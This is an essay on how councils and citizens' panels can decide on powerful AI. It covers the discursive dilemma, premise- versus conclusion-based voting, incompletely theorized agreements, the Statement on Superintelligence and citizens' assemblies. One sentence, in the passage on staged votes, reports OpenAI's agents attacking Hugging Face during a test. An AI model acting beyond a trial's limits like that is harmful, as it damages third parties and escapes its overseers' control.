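Once the deliberation is over, the council has to decide. Suppose its fifteen members form three equal blocs. They all agree that a company should go ahead with a powerful new AI system if, and only if, replacing most human work is desirable and the risk is acceptable. They then vote on all three questions:

| | Is replacing most human work desirable? | Is the risk acceptable? | Should the company go ahead? |
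|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Council | Yes, 10 to 5 | Yes, 10 to 5 | No, 10 to 5 |

Although each bloc is consistent, the council has contradicted itself by accepting both conditions for going ahead and then voting against going ahead. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described it in courts with several judges, and Philip Pettit pointed out that any group that votes on its reasons can face it.

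### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

If the council had voted only on the last question, it would have turned the system down and nobody would have noticed anything odd. Once the premises are explicit, the council has to choose between two procedures, which List compares in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006). Under the premise-based procedure, members vote on each premise and deduce the decision from the results, so the company goes ahead. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the decision and the council takes no official view of the premises, so the company does not go ahead.

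The two procedures can easily disagree. Suppose each voter in a large electorate has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, independently of the other premise and of other voters. About 60% will accept each premise, but only 36% will accept both. List calculates that with two premises the procedures will almost certainly conflict in a large group if that chance is between 50% and about 71%. Real opinions aren't independent in this way, but even if separate polls find majorities for automation and for accepting the risk, there may be no majority for going ahead.

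A better voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a general theorem they had proved two years earlier. It shows that when three or more people vote on connected questions like the council's, no procedure can meet all five of these conditions: it accepts any consistent views, counts voters equally, applies the same rule to every question, answers every question, and always gives consistent answers. The premise-based procedure doesn't apply the same rule to every question, because it deduces one answer from the others. The conclusion-based procedure leaves the premises unanswered.

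The main argument for voting on premises is that a public body owes people reasons for its decisions. A resident who loses her job can challenge the claim that the risk is acceptable, but a vote count alone gives her no claim to challenge. The council can also apply the same reasons to its next decision.

Voting on premises may also be more accurate, if the premises are factual. List considers people who are right 65% of the time about each of two premises. If both premises are true, each person has a 42% chance of accepting both, so a large group that votes on the conclusion will nearly always reject it by mistake. The same group would nearly always get the premises right if it voted on each one separately. This argument hardly applies to the question about human work, which may not have a right answer.

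In other cases the conclusion is easier to judge than the reasons for it. List imagines the board of a space agency whose members can often tell that a shuttle is unsafe but can't agree on which part is faulty. Suppose nine inspectors have the same difficulty with an AI system. Three think it is safe, two think its training is faulty, two its security, and two its monitoring. Six think the system is unsafe, but each component passes by seven votes to two, so a council that voted on each component separately would approve the system.

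Premise votes also give people a reason to misstate their values. Bloc B could stop the company by pretending to dislike the end of human work. List reports a proof that if everyone cares mainly about the outcome and votes accordingly, the two procedures lead to the same decision. Misstated values would also leave the council with a partly false record of its members' values, which defeats the purpose of stating them openly.

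For a step that can't be undone, the council should vote on the conclusion. When both premises must hold, this procedure approves fewer systems, and everyone who votes to go ahead accepts both. It will sometimes stop a system that deserved approval, so choosing it involves the value assumption that wrongly going ahead is worse than wrongly waiting. The council can still publish its members' reasons without voting on them, and the company would learn from these that a safer system could win over bloc B but not bloc C.

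### Four ways to settle it

A majority vote gives Ruth and Daniel an equal say, and protected rights limit what the majority may do to the minority. For example, the council could automate its offices by a simple majority but guarantee that nobody loses their income and that a human hears every housing appeal. Members would still have to agree on the list of rights. Daniel might want a right to useful work, which Ruth would see as his policy restated as a right.

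In a compromise, people accept an arrangement that each considers worse than their own proposal but better than no agreement. This works best when they care most about different things. If Ruth mainly wants to end dull office work and Daniel mainly wants to keep care jobs for people, the council can automate the offices and leave care work to people. Both would prefer this to automating half of each. But the terms also depend on bargaining power. A company that can invest elsewhere can demand a good deal, while people excluded from the negotiations may get nothing.

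Different places can also adopt different rules. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". One town could keep human carers while a neighbouring town automates care, and residents of both could compare the results. Avoiding risk to other places is much harder with an AI system that can act anywhere on the internet.

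Finally, the council could try something and reverse it if it goes badly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to test different ways of life in practice. Philosophers usually call such tests "experiments in living", and Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own youth was one. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all his aims for society were achieved, and realised that he wouldn't. Poetry helped him to recover, and he came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Anderson takes Mill's experience as evidence against Bentham's theory of what is good.

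John Dewey applied a similar idea to government in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), where he wanted people to treat policies as working hypotheses, observe the consequences and revise the policies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on this tradition when they suggest that explicit value assumptions lead to more intelligent experiments in living. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that an experiment needs a hypothesis. If Ruth writes down that people live better without compulsory work, she can also write down what would be evidence against it.

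The council could automate its own offices for two years, keep paying the staff, and ask them before and after whether they are content and feel needed. It would have to retain enough trained people to run the offices again. But a trial with fifty people who know they can return to their jobs can't show what would happen if a whole country stopped working. Some of the staff might also get used to a life they would once have rejected, and Ruth and Daniel could disagree about whether that was a success.

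Each way of settling the matter has trouble with steps that are permanent or that affect everyone:

| | If nobody can undo the step | If the step affects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with rights | The losers can't reverse it by winning the next election | Foreigners and future generations have no vote |
| Compromise | Neither side can renegotiate if the other breaks its promise | Most of the people affected can't take part in the bargaining |
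| Different rules in different places | It can work if the harm stays local | It fails, because no place can opt out |
| Reversible trial | It fails, because the trial is the step itself | A small trial may miss the effects of general use |

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is permanent because nobody can recall every copy. Building a superintelligence could also be permanent, and could affect everyone. Local rules and trials are of little use for such a step, which leaves the council to vote or bargain, with stronger safeguards. It could require a two-thirds majority, but this favours people who prefer the status quo, and waiting also does permanent harm.

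It could also ask for a new vote at each stage, for instance before training, testing and release. This keeps some decisions reversible for longer. But a trial may have effects outside its intended limits, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### The case for leaving values unstated

All these ways of deciding are compatible with stating values openly, but openness can destroy an agreement. Suppose all three blocs want a five-year ban on care homes without human staff. Bloc A thinks machines might make dangerous mistakes, bloc B wants to protect jobs, and bloc C believes old people need human company. Each bloc rejects the other two blocs' reasons. The ban passes unanimously if the council votes on it directly, but if the council votes on the reasons first, each reason loses by ten to five and the ban has no official support. List gives a similar example, in which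 every legislator wants to protect a natural habitat but a majority rejects each proposed reason for protecting it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of settlement an incompletely theorized agreement. His example in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence detailed enough to set them. So the commission based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past, without adopting a general theory of punishment.

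Sunstein gives several reasons for settling matters this way. People with little time can reach a decision, and they needn't attack each other's deepest commitments. A general theory may be too crude for the variety of things people value. Those who lose a case lose only that case, because nobody has officially rejected their view of the world. They may win another time. The law can also change as people's moral views develop. These reasons apply to Ruth and Daniel as much as to judges. Daniel may accept an automated tax office more easily if the council doesn't also declare that useful work has no special value.

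Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. They worried about a split between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who work on the dangers of much more advanced AI. They suggested that the two groups cooperate when a theoretical disagreement seems intractable and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both could support rules against AI-generated disinformation, one group to protect today's elections and the other to help society still think clearly when more powerful systems arrive.

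Stix and Maas also support their proposal with historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, and Stix and Maas think this may have cost them political influence. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the success or that division caused the failure, but they make the proposal plausible.

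### Conflicts that come back

The usual objection is that such agreements only postpone a conflict. Stix and Maas accept much of this, describing the agreements as a stopgap that may break down when AI changes. They also warn that settling too early could end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.

How soon the conflict returns depends on what people have agreed on. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) distinguishes agreement on a general principle from agreement on a particular result. People who agree that murder is wrong may still disagree about abortion, which leaves the hard question to whoever applies the principle. A 60 mph speed limit is clear even to people who share no theory of punishment. Sunstein therefore advises moving to particulars when people disagree about an abstraction. AI policy often does the reverse. For example, people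 who would disagree about every actual system can all sign a promise to develop AI "responsibly".

General wording can still be useful. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" makes it possible to write constitutions. But a constitution usually comes with courts that can spend generations working out what its phrases mean. A vague agreement on AI may have no similar body to interpret it, and companies may build the systems before anyone has settled what the agreement means.

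Sunstein is mainly describing judges, though, and he notes that people in democratic politics may freely appeal to large theories, as the women's and environmental movements did. He thinks it right to challenge people's deepest commitments when these rest on clear errors or deny human dignity, or when a real problem can't be solved otherwise. He also concedes that the past averages the Sentencing Commission used may have contained ignorance or prejudice, and a council deciding about transformative AI has no past averages to use.

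Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, defends these agreements as a way to make progress over time. This argument fits a series of small measures, which people can correct as they learn, better than it fits a single decision that settles the future of human work.

### When values can stay unstated

List describes a case in which it would be plainly wrong to decide without giving reasons. Three judges all want to imprison a defendant, but each believes he committed a different crime, so no charge has the support of more than one judge. A court can't imprison him on that basis, because it owes him a reason. Nobody has a comparable complaint when legislators protect a habitat for different reasons.

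A council can therefore leave values out of an agreement if four conditions hold:

1. Its supporters agree on what would break it.
2. They would want the same measure for the same length of time, whichever of their reasons they went by.
3. They can review it before their reasons lead to different policies.
4. Anyone who bears a serious burden still gets a reason that most of the council accepts.

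The care-home rule can pass if it requires, for example, one human carer on every shift. Bloc A might want to drop it once machines are safe, and bloc C might want to keep it forever, but both want it for the next five years. They can debate an extension when those years are up. Higher fees are a burden, though a much lighter one than prison. If the rule would force poor residents out of their homes, the council would owe them a shared reason.

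When a condition fails, members need to state only the values that affect the point in dispute. Organisers can't check the conditions without knowing people's reasons, so they should still collect everyone's values, in private if necessary. They can then decide which values the agreement has to mention.

### A statement that almost anyone could sign

The Statement on Superintelligence is a good test of this rule. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Prince Harry (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon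 and Steve Wozniak*).

Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence gave different reasons for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, said the proposal wasn't a ban "in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about machines that imitate people and make money from advertising.

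The statement fails the first condition for an agreement without shared values. Hardin's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the statement's definition requires AI to significantly outperform humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the statement's. The statement also doesn't explain how to measure consensus or buy-in.

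It fails the second condition too. Suppose scientists agree in 2035 that they can build a superintelligence safely. Bengio's remark suggests he might then support going ahead if the public did, while Moore would still object on moral grounds. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* acknowledges a similar difficulty, that people who don't want a permanent ban may have to ally with people who do.

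The public disagrees in the same way. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unless they change their minds, public support can't exceed 70%, so it could count as "strong" if the threshold is 55% but not if it is 75%.

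The statement does better on the third condition, because governments could review a prohibition and lift it. On the fourth, it gives the companies it would restrain two reasons its signatories publicly share, safety and public consent. The appeal to public consent also lets both supporters and opponents of a permanent ban sign, since each side can try to persuade the public later. Both sides have agreed on who should have a say, which is more than a vague call for "responsible" AI would achieve.

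Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objected that any version precise enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". He is probably right, but this isn't a decisive objection to a public appeal. The signatures show that people with very different politics oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but not that they support any particular law. A government that wanted to write one would have to ask the signatories what they would accept.

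A plan with a date makes some of these differences visible. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who wants a permanent ban can't accept 2040 as the final goal, while someone who expects scientists to solve the safety problem by 2032 may think that is too late. Fewer people might sign such a plan, but those who did would better understand what they were agreeing to.

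### Who has to act on the result

Even a clear decision binds only the people the voters have authority over. The council can instruct its own staff and contractors, but it can't stop a company abroad from training a model. National laws reach further, but a prohibition on superintelligence would probably need a treaty. A citizens' panel usually can't bind anybody. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in 2020 that it shouldn't, because its members form their views after hearing evidence that other citizens haven't heard, and those citizens shouldn't be expected to defer to them blindly. A referendum can meet this objection, and so can a vote by elected representatives who have to defend their decision.

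Governments have used the results of citizens' assemblies in different ways. After an Irish assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters supported repeal. In British Columbia, nearly 58% of voters supported the citizens' assembly's proposed electoral system in 2005, but the government required 60%, so the old system stayed. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without a filter", then rejected three and weakened others. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

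Companies have more freedom to ignore such results. In 2012 Facebook asked its users whether to abolish their right to vote on its policies. Of the roughly 670,000 who voted, 88% wanted to keep it. But the result was binding only if 30% of Facebook's more than one billion users voted, so the company abolished the right anyway. Collective Constitutional AI gave the public some influence over how Anthropic's chatbot behaves, but no say in whether the company should build more powerful systems.

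Critics sometimes say that participation is merely decoration, and this is fair when a company has already made its decision and then cites a panel as evidence of public consent. Sherry Arnstein made a classic version of the charge in 1969. She put consultation on the fourth rung of an eight-rung ladder of citizen participation, and classed it as tokenism when citizens have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning. The charge is too harsh when a sponsor says from the start that it only wants advice, since advice can still be useful.

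To find out whether a process changed anything, we need to know what the sponsor would otherwise have done. A company that follows a panel's advice may have planned to do the same thing anyway, and one that rejects the advice may have good reasons. Better signs of influence include these:

- The sponsor published its plan before the panel met, and later changed it for reasons that appear in the panel's report.
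- The panel could recommend not building the system, and the sponsor hadn't yet signed contracts that made this impractical.
- The sponsor answered every recommendation by a fixed date, including those of the minority, and explained each refusal.
- The change cost the sponsor something, such as money or a delayed release.

The council can check its own openness in the same way. Before the panel meets, each council member could write down how they would vote on the AI system and give the note to the town clerk in a sealed envelope. After the final vote, the clerk would open the envelopes, and anyone who had changed their mind would say which argument or witness persuaded them. If nobody had, Ruth and Daniel could reasonably question whether the panel was worth paying for.
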